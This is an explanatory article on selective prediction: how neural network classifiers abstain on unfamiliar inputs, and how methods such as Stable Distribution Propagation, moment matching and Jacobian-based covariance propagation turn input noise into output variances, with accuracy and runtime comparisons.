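# Selective prediction on out-of-distribution inputs using propagated uncertainty

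## What it means for a network to abstain on unfamiliar inputs

A neural network that reads handwritten digits has ten possible answers, the digits 0 to 9. If it is given a handwritten letter Q, it still computes a score for each digit, and the software around it still reports the digit with the highest score. Any digit it reports will be wrong, and training on more digits would not help because the right answer is not among the ten. The system should abstain, which here means reporting no digit and passing the image to a person. *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (Petersen, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) tests this case with a set in which half of the images are digits and half are letters.

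In selective prediction, a system can either answer or abstain on each input. Older work calls this classification with a reject option. An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data, such as a letter shown to a network trained on digits. Distribution shift is the broader term for any change between training and deployment, either in the inputs or in how they relate to the right answers. It is often less obvious than a letter among digits. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) gives the example of a medical model that is trained on 2020 data from one large urban hospital but must still work in 2023, including for rural patients.

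To decide when to abstain, the system needs a number that tends to be high when its answer is likely to be wrong. One candidate is the predictive variance, which measures how much the network's output would change if its input or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were slightly different.

### A prediction function and a rule for using it

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair $(f, g)$. The function $f$ is an ordinary classifier, and $g$ decides whether to use its answer. In the most common version, $g$ compares an uncertainty score $u(x)$ with a threshold $\tau$:

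$$(f,g)(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } u(x) \le \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } u(x) > \tau \end{cases}$$

The system answers when $g(x)$ is 1 and abstains when it is 0. Some authors use a confidence score instead of an uncertainty score and answer when it is high enough, which is the same rule with the sign flipped. The definition also covers regression, where $f$ returns a quantity such as the volume of a heart chamber.

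Two numbers describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers:

$$\phi(f,g) = \mathbb{E}[g(x)]$$

Selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs:

$$R(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi(f,g)}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the inputs the system receives, $y$ is the right answer, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

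Suppose a digit classifier receives 500 digits and 500 letters, and labels 490 of the digits correctly. If it answers on every image, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 51%. Suppose a rule then rejects 450 of the letters and 50 of the digits, including 8 of the 10 mislabeled ones. The system now answers on 500 images and gets 52 wrong, 50 of them letters, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 10.4%.

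Neither number is very informative alone, since a system that refuses every input makes no errors. Gustafsson and colleagues call the share of answered inputs the "prediction rate" and use "coverage" to mean interval coverage, the share of true values that fall inside a model's predicted intervals. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

The reject option began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered characters blurred by worn printing and noisy devices, and derived the system with the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. If an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of $c$, Chow's rule is to answer only when the probability of the most likely class is at least $1-c$, because the expected loss from answering is then no more than $c$. This is optimal if the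 probabilities are exactly right, and Chow assumed that they were known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) dropped that assumption and studied what a learner can guarantee from a finite sample. For noise-free problems, their strategy answers only where every classifier consistent with the training data agrees. It never errs, and if the set of candidate classifiers is finite, the share of refused inputs shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a trained network and a confidence score, and use a labelled sample to search for a threshold that keeps the selective risk below a chosen target with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network classified about 93.5% of validation images correctly. With a target of 1% error, it answered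 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

That guarantee holds only if the labelled sample and the later inputs come from the same distribution, so it does not apply to letters if the threshold was chosen on digits.

### Reasons to abstain

A network can have reason to abstain because an input is noisy, because its right answer is ambiguous, or because it is unlike the training data. A smudged 7 is noisy because it has a right answer, but the image has lost part of the evidence for it. A road scene in dense fog is also noisy, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) suggests that a good uncertainty estimate could prompt an autonomous car to slow down or stop in such conditions. A crisp stroke that half of all readers call a 1 and half call a 7 is ambiguous, and a sharper camera would not settle it. The letter Q may be sharp and clear to any reader but still be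 unlike anything in the training data of a network trained only on digits.

The literature more often uses two categories. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right relationship between input and answer, from novelty rejection, where the input is too different from the training examples. They have no separate category for noise. Noise that blurs two classes together produces ambiguity, while noise from a broken sensor can produce an outlier, which they count as novelty. Their other sources of novelty include situations missing from the training set, inputs an attacker constructs to mislead the classifier, and gradual drift in the data.

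A single uncertainty score merges all of this into one number, so it can justify a refusal without identifying the reason for it. Some methods keep the reasons separate. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of one label. In a two-class problem, it treats a set with both labels as ambiguity and an empty set as novelty, and answers only when the set holds exactly one label.

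Researchers also distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the data leave undecided. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions: will a coin land heads or tails, and does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds both times, but a dictionary would resolve only their uncertainty about the word.

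Uncertainty from noise or overlapping classes is aleatoric, and uncertainty from unfamiliar inputs is epistemic. More examples of the same kind will not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds together, points out that measuring additional features of each input sometimes will. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review comparing usage in physics and machine learning, observes that researchers usually treat a neural network's epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about its weights. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and more data would rule some of them out.

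The reasons for abstaining do not always match the types of uncertainty. Suppose a model can only draw straight boundaries, but the true boundary is curved. Hendrickx and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to ambiguity, while Hüllermeier and Waegeman classify the same mismatch as epistemic uncertainty, even though more data would not fix it.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the split between the two kinds of uncertainty is incoherent as researchers use it. They find epistemic uncertainty defined in terms of data density, information and variance, which are different quantities. They also object to the common claim that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. The second objection matters more for abstention, because a score labelled epistemic does not necessarily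 rise on unfamiliar inputs, so someone has to test whether it does.

### The softmax baseline

The usual score to beat requires no new machinery. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The maximum softmax probability, the largest probability the network assigns to any class, serves as a confidence score, and one minus it serves as an uncertainty score. Using a network's largest output to measure confidence predates deep learning. In *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, Garris and Wilson tested a simple threshold on the largest output of a network that read hand-printed text.

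Softmax handles unfamiliar inputs poorly because its denominator sums over only the known classes. It has no term for "none of these", so the probabilities of the digits must add up to 100% whatever the input. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. If three classes have logits 5, 2 and 1, the top class gets about 94%. Subtracting 10 from each gives −5, −8 and −9, and the top class still gets about 94%. If low logits across all classes were a sign that the input fits none of them, softmax would remove that information.

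The network rarely responds to a letter by spreading its probability evenly, at 10% per digit. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes this to the exponential function, which turns small gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities. The paper's digit classifier, which misread only 1.69% of test digits, gave its top class an average probability of 86% for handwritten characters from other alphabets, 92% for letters in printed typefaces and 91% for random noise.

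Those figures show that the score is useless as a probability, but a threshold needs only a ranking, and the ranking was much better. A randomly chosen digit got a higher maximum probability than a randomly chosen typeface letter 85% of the time, and a higher one than a randomly chosen handwritten character 96% of the time. Most familiar digits scored above the letters' 92%. The method became the standard baseline because it needs no extra computation, works on any trained classifier and ranks inputs reasonably well. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as hard to surpass five years later.

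The softmax score can match or beat a variance as a basis for abstaining. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared it with a score based on dropout, which switches off random units in the network. They ran the network repeatedly on each image and took the variance of the output for the most likely class. The two scores performed almost identically on the CIFAR collections. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, when the network answered 60% of images, its error was about 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the variance. These were familiar images, so the result does not settle which score works better on unfamiliar ones, but it does show that softmax is a strong baseline.

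### Variance, and two ways to get it

If the digit classifier runs many times on the same image, each time with a different small random disturbance added to the pixels, the logit for "4" varies slightly between runs. Its mean is the average of these values. Its variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is in the same units as the logit. For example, the values 2, 3 and 4 have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2/3.

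The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise and fall together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. A covariance matrix contains these values for every pair in a set of outputs. For ten logits, it is a ten-by-ten table with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else.

A Gaussian distribution is a bell curve, completely determined by its mean and variance. About 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 95% within two. For several quantities at once, the means and the covariance matrix determine the distribution. Gaussians are convenient here because a computer can store a whole distribution as a short list of numbers.

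Covariance between logits can change the decision to abstain even when the individual variances stay the same. Suppose the logit for "4" has mean 3, the logit for "9" has mean 2, and both are Gaussian with variance 1. The variance of their difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. If the logits vary independently, this variance is 2, and "4" has the larger logit in about 76% of runs. If their covariance is 0.9, the variance of the difference falls to 0.2, and "4" has the larger logit in about 99% of runs.

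Bickford Smith and colleagues show that a model's variance equals the expected squared error of its best guess if the model's beliefs are right. They add that these beliefs are not generally guaranteed to match reality. A network can therefore have a small output variance on a letter and still be wrong every time.

The direct way to estimate the variance is Monte Carlo sampling, which carries out the thought experiment by drawing many random disturbances of the input, or many settings of the weights, running the network with each and measuring the spread of the outputs. It is simple, but a hundred samples require a hundred passes through the network for every input. Uncertainty propagation instead calculates how each layer changes a mean and a spread. Petersen and colleagues do this for noise in the input, and estimate that it takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes when they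 track only a spread for each unit and ignore covariances. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) does it for uncertainty in the weights of large modern networks, with two to three times the computation of one pass. Propagation needs less computation than sampling because it approximates. A nonlinear layer turns a Gaussian into a different kind of distribution, and the calculation must replace that with a simpler one before the next layer.

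## Passing input noise through a network to get an output variance

Suppose a network $f$ receives an image $x$ plus a small random disturbance $\epsilon$, such as camera sensor noise. To get an output variance, a propagation method has to describe the distribution of $f(x+\epsilon)$. Computing this distribution exactly is feasible only for tiny networks, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of units. Propagation methods therefore approximate it by tracking only a center and a spread at each layer.

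Most networks alternate between affine layers, which take weighted sums of their inputs and add constants, and nonlinearities, which transform each sum separately. The variance after an affine layer can be computed exactly from the covariance of its inputs, so the methods differ in how they handle nonlinearities and in whether they keep the covariances between units.

### Affine layers

An affine layer computes $y = Ax + b$, where $A$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a list of constants, or biases. If its input has mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, its output has the following mean and covariance:

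$$\mu \mapsto A\mu + b, \qquad \Sigma \mapsto A\Sigma A^\top$$

This rule is exact for any input distribution with finite variance, and a Gaussian input gives a Gaussian output. The biases shift the mean but do not affect the variance. For a single unit that computes $3x_1 - x_2$, the rule gives a variance of $9\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1) + \mathrm{Var}(x_2) - 6\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)$. Convolutions and average pooling are also affine, as is batch normalization in a trained network, so the rule covers most of the arithmetic in an image classifier.

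The covariance matrix of a layer with 1,000 units has a million entries. Diagonal propagation avoids storing it by keeping only the 1,000 variances. It squares each weight and adds up the incoming variances $v_j$:

$$v_i \mapsto \sum_j A_{ij}^2\, v_j$$

In general, this is correct only if the incoming units are uncorrelated.

### Moment matching at a ReLU

The most common nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. If the input is Gaussian with mean 0, the output is exactly zero with probability one half, and the rest of its distribution follows the positive half of the bell curve. This distribution is not Gaussian, so a propagation method has to approximate it with a Gaussian.

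Moment matching picks the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the true output. Frey and Hinton (1998), in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, derived the formulas while studying networks that model data as the product of layers of noisy hidden units. For a ReLU whose input has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the output has mean $m$ and variance $v$:

$$m = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

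$$v = (\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \mu\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) - m^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the mean is about 0.40 and the variance is about 0.34.

Twenty years later, Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, used these formulas in deep convolutional networks. Their procedure, assumed density filtering, is a form of diagonal propagation in which each layer takes in and returns a mean and a variance for every unit. They assume that independent Gaussian noise corrupts the input, and the size of that noise is the only extra parameter. For max pooling, which returns the largest of several values, they repeatedly apply the exact formulas for the mean and variance of the larger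 of two Gaussians until one value is left.

They converted FlowNet, a network that estimates motion between video frames, to propagate variance, and trained it in that form. The converted network's average error on one set of film clips was 4.39, against 4.58 for an ordinary version, and its predicted uncertainty was high where its errors were large.

Training with the propagation in place matters because moment matching changes the means as well as the variances. If a unit's input has mean 0 and $\sigma$ is 1, moment matching passes 0.40 to the next layer, where the unit would normally output 0. In a network trained the usual way, these shifts change the predictions, and Petersen and colleagues warn that the predictions become poor.

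A drawback of training with propagation is that a network can learn to output useful uncertainties even if the propagation is inaccurate. Good results after training, like those for FlowNet, therefore do not show that the computed variance is the real effect of the input noise. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately wrong formula. If $Z$ has variance 1, then $aZ$ has variance $a^2$. Suppose the propagation code uses $2a$ instead, and the variance that best fits the training data is 8. Training will settle on $a = 4$, so the code will output 8, although the true variance of $aZ$ is 16.

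### Linearization at a ReLU

Petersen and colleagues take a different approach in their method, Stable Distribution Propagation (SDP). They replace each nonlinearity $f$ by its tangent at the mean, which is called local linearization:

$$(\mu, \sigma) \mapsto \big(f(\mu),\; |f'(\mu)|\,\sigma\big)$$

A ReLU has slope 1 above zero and slope 0 below it, so the rule is very simple:

$$(\mu,\sigma) \mapsto \begin{cases} (\mu,\sigma) & \text{if } \mu \ge 0 \\ (0,0) & \text{if } \mu < 0 \end{cases}$$

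An active unit passes its distribution through unchanged, and an inactive unit outputs zero with no uncertainty. The means are the values the network already computes, so SDP can add a variance to a trained network's outputs without changing its predictions.

Petersen and colleagues prove that, for a single ReLU, this method gives the Gaussian closest to the true output distribution in total variation distance, even though it looks cruder than moment matching. For two distributions with densities $p$ and $q$, this distance is $\frac{1}{2}\int |p-q|$, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They chose this distance because errors compound from layer to layer, and minimizing it keeps as much probability as possible in exactly the right place.

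To prove this, let $p_0$ be the probability that the noisy input is below zero, which is also the size of the spike in the true output. A Gaussian with nonzero variance puts no probability on the single point zero, so its distance from the true output is at least $p_0$. The only other candidate worth considering is a Gaussian with zero variance at zero, and its distance is $1-p_0$.

- If $\mu > 0$, then $p_0$ is less than one half. The unchanged input distribution matches the true output everywhere above zero and misplaces only the part below zero, so its distance is exactly $p_0$. No other Gaussian does better.
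- If $\mu < 0$, then $p_0$ is more than one half. The spike at zero has distance $1-p_0$, which is less than one half, so it beats every Gaussian with a spread.
- If $\mu = 0$, the two options tie at one half, and the rule keeps the spread.

The theorem covers one unit with a Gaussian input, not a whole layer or network. It also does not cover other nonlinearities, which Petersen and colleagues test only by experiment.

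Total variation also measures how much probability is misplaced but not how far, while variance depends heavily on that distance. The following values, for inputs with standard deviation 1, show the difference.

| Mean input | True output mean | True output variance | Linearized mean | Linearized variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
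| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 0.96 | 2 | 1 |

Linearization gives a variance of 0 when the input mean is just below zero and 1 when it is just above. The true variance is about 0.34 in both cases, and moment matching gives the correct value for this single unit. Abstention uses the variance as a score, so optimality in total variation is not quite the right guarantee here.

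The problem affects only units whose mean input is within a few standard deviations of zero. Few units are that close when the noise is small, but many are when it is large, and some of their variances will be too high and others too low.

A leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero instead of a flat line, makes the jump slightly smaller. With a slope of 0.1, the linearized variance goes from 0.01 to 1. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) reports that linearization works particularly well with leaky ReLUs. Petersen and colleagues found only a small difference between leaky and ordinary ReLUs in their tests. On a network with four layers of nonlinearities, their method's overlap with the true output at low noise was 0.969 with leaky ReLUs and 0.979 with ordinary ones. At ten times that noise, the overlap was 0.886 with leaky ReLUs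 and 0.875 with ordinary ones.

### One Jacobian for the whole network

Linearization has a practical advantage when a method keeps covariances. At each layer, the tangent is an affine function, so the exact affine rule applies to it. If $J_1, J_2, \dots, J_L$ are the matrices of slopes of the $L$ layers, the output covariance is

$$\Sigma_{\text{out}} = J_L \cdots J_2 J_1\, \Sigma_{\text{in}}\, J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_L^\top$$

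By the chain rule, the product $J_L \cdots J_2 J_1$ is the matrix of derivatives of the whole network's outputs with respect to its inputs. This is the network's Jacobian, $J$, so the formula reduces to

$$\Sigma_{\text{out}} = J\, \Sigma_{\text{in}}\, J^\top$$

The formula uses derivatives like those that standard deep learning software already computes during training, and it doesn't require a covariance matrix for any intermediate layer. Statisticians call it the delta method, and it is much older than neural networks. Experimental scientists use it to work out how measurement errors affect a calculated result.

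If every pixel has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of output $k$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f_k) = \sigma^2 \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

The variance is therefore the noise level times the squared length of the output's gradient at $x$, which measures how steep the network is there. For a fixed noise level, two images get different variances only because the network is steeper at one than at the other.

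A network of affine layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, and its slope changes only when some unit switches on or off. The formula gives the exact covariance if the noise is too small to switch any unit. If the noise often switches units, the formula still uses only the slope at $x$, not the slopes of neighboring pieces.

Kuang and Lin show how inaccurate linearization can be, using a network that consists of one sine function. If the input has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, linearization gives an output variance of $\sigma^2$, because the sine has slope 1 at zero. The true variance is $(1-e^{-2\sigma^2})/2$, which never exceeds one half. For an input variance of 100, the linearized variance is 200 times the true variance.

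### What goes wrong without covariances

A small network shows why covariances matter. Let the input $x$ have mean 1 and variance 0.01, and let it feed two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$$

The inputs to the two ReLUs have means 1 and 2 and standard deviations 0.2 and 0.1. Both means are at least five standard deviations above zero, so both units are almost always on and linearization is almost exact. The variance of $h_1$ is $4 \times 0.01 = 0.04$, and that of $h_2$ is 0.01. Because both units depend on the same $x$, their covariance is $2 \times 0.01 = 0.02$.

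Full propagation keeps this covariance, and diagonal propagation drops it. The effect depends on what the next layer does with the two units.

| Output | Simplifies to | Full propagation | Diagonal propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 - h_2$ | $x - 2$ | $0.04 + 0.01 - 0.04 = 0.01$ | $0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05$ |
| $h_1 + h_2$ | $3x$ | $0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09$ | $0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05$ |

The full rule gives the correct variance for both the sum and the difference. Diagonal propagation gives them the same variance, although the true variance of the sum is nine times that of the difference. Its estimate is five times the true value for the difference and a little over half the true value for the sum.

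In real networks the error can be much larger. Kuang and Lin give the example of $m$ hidden units that all copy the same input, which has variance 1, and an output that averages them. The average equals the input, so its variance is also 1. Diagonal propagation treats the copies as independent, so their noise partly cancels in the average and the computed variance is $1/m$. With 100 units, that is 1% of the true variance, and the same underestimate can occur again at the next layer.

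A similar decay appears in a network that Petersen and colleagues trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements with four inputs and three species. The network has four hidden layers of 100 units each. All the units in a layer depend on the same four noisy inputs, so they are far from independent. With an input standard deviation of 0.1, diagonal linearization gave output standard deviations that were 1% to 2% of the true values, and diagonal moment matching gave 2% to 4%. When the two methods included covariances, both came within about 1% of the true values.

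In the two-unit example, the factor by which diagonal propagation misstates the variance depends on how the weights combine the units. Diagonal propagation can therefore get the order of the outputs' variances wrong, as well as their scale. Rescaling the abstention threshold would correct for a constant factor, but it can't correct the order.

### Moment matching with covariances

Moment matching can also keep covariances, but it needs the covariance between every pair of ReLU outputs, and for a long time there was no exact formula for general Gaussian inputs. Wu and colleagues proposed an approximation in 2019 as part of a method for networks with uncertain weights. Petersen and colleagues call this approximation DVIA and use it as their main comparison.

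Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, found an infinite series that gives the covariance as precisely as one likes. For two ReLUs with inputs $y_i$ and $y_j$ and outputs $z_i$ and $z_j$, the first term is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j) \approx \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,y_j)$$

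Linearization multiplies the covariance by each unit's slope at the mean, which is either 0 or 1. The series instead uses the unit's average slope over the noise, which equals the probability that the unit is on. For a unit whose mean input is just above zero, this factor is about one half instead of 1, and it changes continuously as the mean crosses zero.

Wright and colleagues compared the formulas with numerical integration for pairs of inputs with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.5. The largest error was 0.116 for the 2019 approximation, 0.020 for the first term of the series and 0.0004 for the first four terms. They then added noise to images of handwritten digits and passed it through a small convolutional network. The variance from 75,000 random samples was on average between 0.1% and 0.9% higher than the computed variance, depending on the logit.

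Petersen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that exact moment matching with covariances is intractable even for very small networks. Two papers have since made progress. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) gives exact expressions for the output mean and variance of a network with one hidden ReLU layer and a Gaussian input. Kuang and Lin derive closed formulas for a layer of ReLUs and for several other nonlinearities, including GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU), and also cover layers with skip connections.

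Even with exact formulas for each layer, the result for a deep network is approximate, because the method replaces each layer's output with a Gaussian before passing it to the next layer. Kuang and Lin construct a case where this fails. A hidden unit outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, so moment matching replaces its output with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1. A later unit switches on only if its input is above 3. The hidden unit never outputs more than 2, so the later unit's true variance is zero. But the Gaussian is above 3 about 2% of the time, so the computed variance is positive.

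On average, though, their method was far more accurate than linearization. They measured error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the computed Gaussian and one with the correct mean and covariance. On a varied set of small random networks with large input noise, linearization's median error was about 340 times theirs. With small noise, their error was lower in all 32 cases where linearization gave a finite result. They also prove that for smooth nonlinearities, which do not include the ReLU, halving the noise cuts linearization's error by a factor of about 4 and moment matching's by a factor of about 16.

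These results weaken the accuracy argument for linearization, at least for computing a variance. Linearization still has the advantage of needing less computation, because moment matching with covariances must carry a full matrix through every layer. Kuang and Lin did not test large problems, and their formulas do not cover the softmax or transformer attention layers.

### Cauchy noise

SDP can also propagate noise whose variance is undefined, such as Cauchy noise. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its parameters are its median $x_0$ and a scale $\gamma$, and half of its probability lies within $\gamma$ of the median. About 6% of Cauchy values fall more than $10\gamma$ from the median, while a Gaussian value almost never falls more than ten standard deviations from its mean. Cauchy noise is a natural model for a sensor that is usually accurate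 but occasionally makes very large errors.

The Cauchy distribution has no mean or variance because its tails are too heavy. Far from the center, the probability of values near $t$ falls in proportion to $1/t^2$. These values contribute their size times their probability to the mean, so their contributions fall only as $1/t$, and the sum grows without limit. Contributions to the variance depend on the squared size, so they do not fall at all.

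A ReLU cuts off the lower tail but leaves the upper one, so the output still has an infinite mean. Moment matching therefore fails, because it requires a finite mean and variance. Linearization still works because it uses only a center, a scale and a slope. The proof that it is optimal also holds, because the proof uses only the probability that the input is below zero, which is more than one half exactly when the median is negative.

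Affine layers are also simple, thanks to a property that gives SDP its name. A family of distributions is stable if sums of independent members stay in the family. Gaussians are stable, and their variances add. Cauchy distributions are stable too, but their scales add. For a layer with weights $A$ and independent Cauchy inputs, the rule is

$$x_0 \mapsto A x_0 + b, \qquad \gamma_i \mapsto \sum_j |A_{ij}|\,\gamma_j$$

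Applying this rule layer by layer has the same problem as diagonal propagation of Gaussians. In the network with $h_1$ and $h_2$, an input with scale 0.1 gives hidden scales of 0.2 and 0.1, and the rule then gives 0.3 for both the sum and the difference. That is right for the sum, which is $3x$, but three times the correct value for the difference, which is $x-2$. For noise that is independent across inputs, Petersen and colleagues instead use the Jacobian to compute the scale of output $k$ as $\sum_j |J_{kj}|\,\gamma_j$, which correctly gives 0.3 for the sum and 0.1 for the difference.

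The Gaussian rule adds up squared derivatives and the Cauchy rule adds up absolute derivatives, so the two can rank images differently. Suppose a logit has derivative 10 with respect to one pixel of image A and 0 with respect to the rest, and derivative 1 with respect to each of 100 pixels of image B. If every pixel has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the logit's standard deviation is $10\sigma$ for both images. With Cauchy noise of scale $\gamma$, the logit's scale is $10\gamma$ for A and $100\gamma$ for B. The Cauchy version therefore gives a higher score to images where the network is slightly sensitive to many pixels. In the original paper's test of abstention on digits and letters, the Cauchy version did somewhat better than the Gaussian version.

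### Accuracy against sampling

Petersen and colleagues checked how close the computed distributions are to the true ones by training ten networks on Iris, each with four ReLU layers. They estimated the true output distribution with a million random samples and measured its overlap with each method's Gaussian. The overlap is one minus the total variation distance, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Input standard deviation | SDP with covariances | DVIA | Diagonal linearization | Diagonal moment matching |
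|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

At the lowest noise level, SDP with covariances has an overlap of 0.979, while the diagonal methods reach 0.236 and 0.261. Keeping covariances matters much more than the choice between linearization and moment matching.

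The overlap falls as the noise grows, because more units switch on and off and the true output looks less like a Gaussian. It also falls with depth. At the lowest noise level, SDP's overlap fell from 0.987 with one ReLU layer to 0.924 with 24. The three highest noise levels are stress tests, since the flowers' measurements are only a few centimeters.

SDP also did better than sampling with a realistic number of samples. A Gaussian fitted to 100 samples had an overlap of 0.945 at the lowest noise level, and one fitted to 1,000 samples had 0.954. (The paper's main table gives 0.808 for 100 samples, but according to its appendix that figure is for 5.)

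SDP's output standard deviations were within 8% of the true values at input standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, but about twice the true values at 10. Even so, SDP's overlap at 10 was 0.76, compared with 0.71 for a Gaussian fitted to 1,000 samples, which must have had roughly the right variance. A high overlap therefore does not guarantee an accurate variance, which is the same trade-off as for a single ReLU. With still more noise, SDP's output standard deviations were 2.5 to 2.9 times too high, and DVIA's were too low by a similar factor.

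SDP's lead over DVIA also depends on the measure. The Wasserstein distance reflects how far probability would have to move, as well as how much. With an input standard deviation of 1, DVIA's Wasserstein distance from the true distribution was 6.4, slightly smaller than SDP's 6.6, while diagonal moment matching's was much larger, at 21.4.

Petersen and colleagues ran one test on a larger network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They added noise to 500 test images, recorded how often the network chose each class over 5,000 samples per image, and compared these frequencies with those each method predicted. The table gives the average total variation distance between the two, so lower is better.

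| Noise in the image | SDP with covariances | Diagonal linearization | Diagonal moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0007 | 0.0031 | 0.0211 |
| 0.02 | 0.0032 | 0.0089 | 0.0217 |
| 0.05 | 0.0114 | 0.0216 | 0.0243 |
| 0.1 | 0.0367 | 0.0490 | 0.0435 |

SDP with covariances was best at every noise level, but the diagonal methods look far better here than on Iris, probably in part because this test compares the chosen classes, not the logits, and slight noise rarely changes the class. If the network always chooses the same class for an image, a method can give a variance that is far too small and still predict the class frequencies perfectly. The test shows that SDP runs on a network of this size and predicts how often noise will change the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the variances are accurate.

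Diagonal moment matching did worst at the lowest noise level, where the problem should be easiest. This is consistent with the method shifting the means, which the ResNet was not trained to expect.

### Running time

The extra accuracy of covariances has a price. Petersen and colleagues timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set on a single graphics processor.

| Network | No propagation | Diagonal linearization | Diagonal moment matching | SDP with covariances |
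|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-layer convolutional network | 6.29 s | 6.31 s | 6.33 s | 20.8 s |
| ResNet-18 | 9.85 s | 28.5 s | 30.7 s | 251 s |

For the ResNet-18, diagonal propagation takes about 3 times as long as ordinary training, and SDP with covariances takes about 25 times as long. Gast and Roth found a similar slowdown for diagonal propagation. Their converted FlowNet processed 38 frames per second, compared with 106 for the ordinary network. Their comparison network based on random sampling processed 3 frames per second with 30 samples.

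DVIA required too much computation to run on either CIFAR-10 network. The computation grows with the number of units in the widest layer. Petersen and colleagues estimated that one DVIA pass through a network that classifies handwritten digits would take as long as 12,500 ordinary passes.

SDP with covariances needs the network's Jacobian, which takes roughly as many network evaluations as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer. A digit classifier with 784 pixels and ten classes needs about ten evaluations. A classifier with 1,000 classes would need about 1,000, so drawing a few hundred random samples would take less compute. A system that only needs the variance of one quantity, such as the gap between the two highest logits, can avoid most of this computation, because the gradient of a single number takes only one forward and one backward pass.

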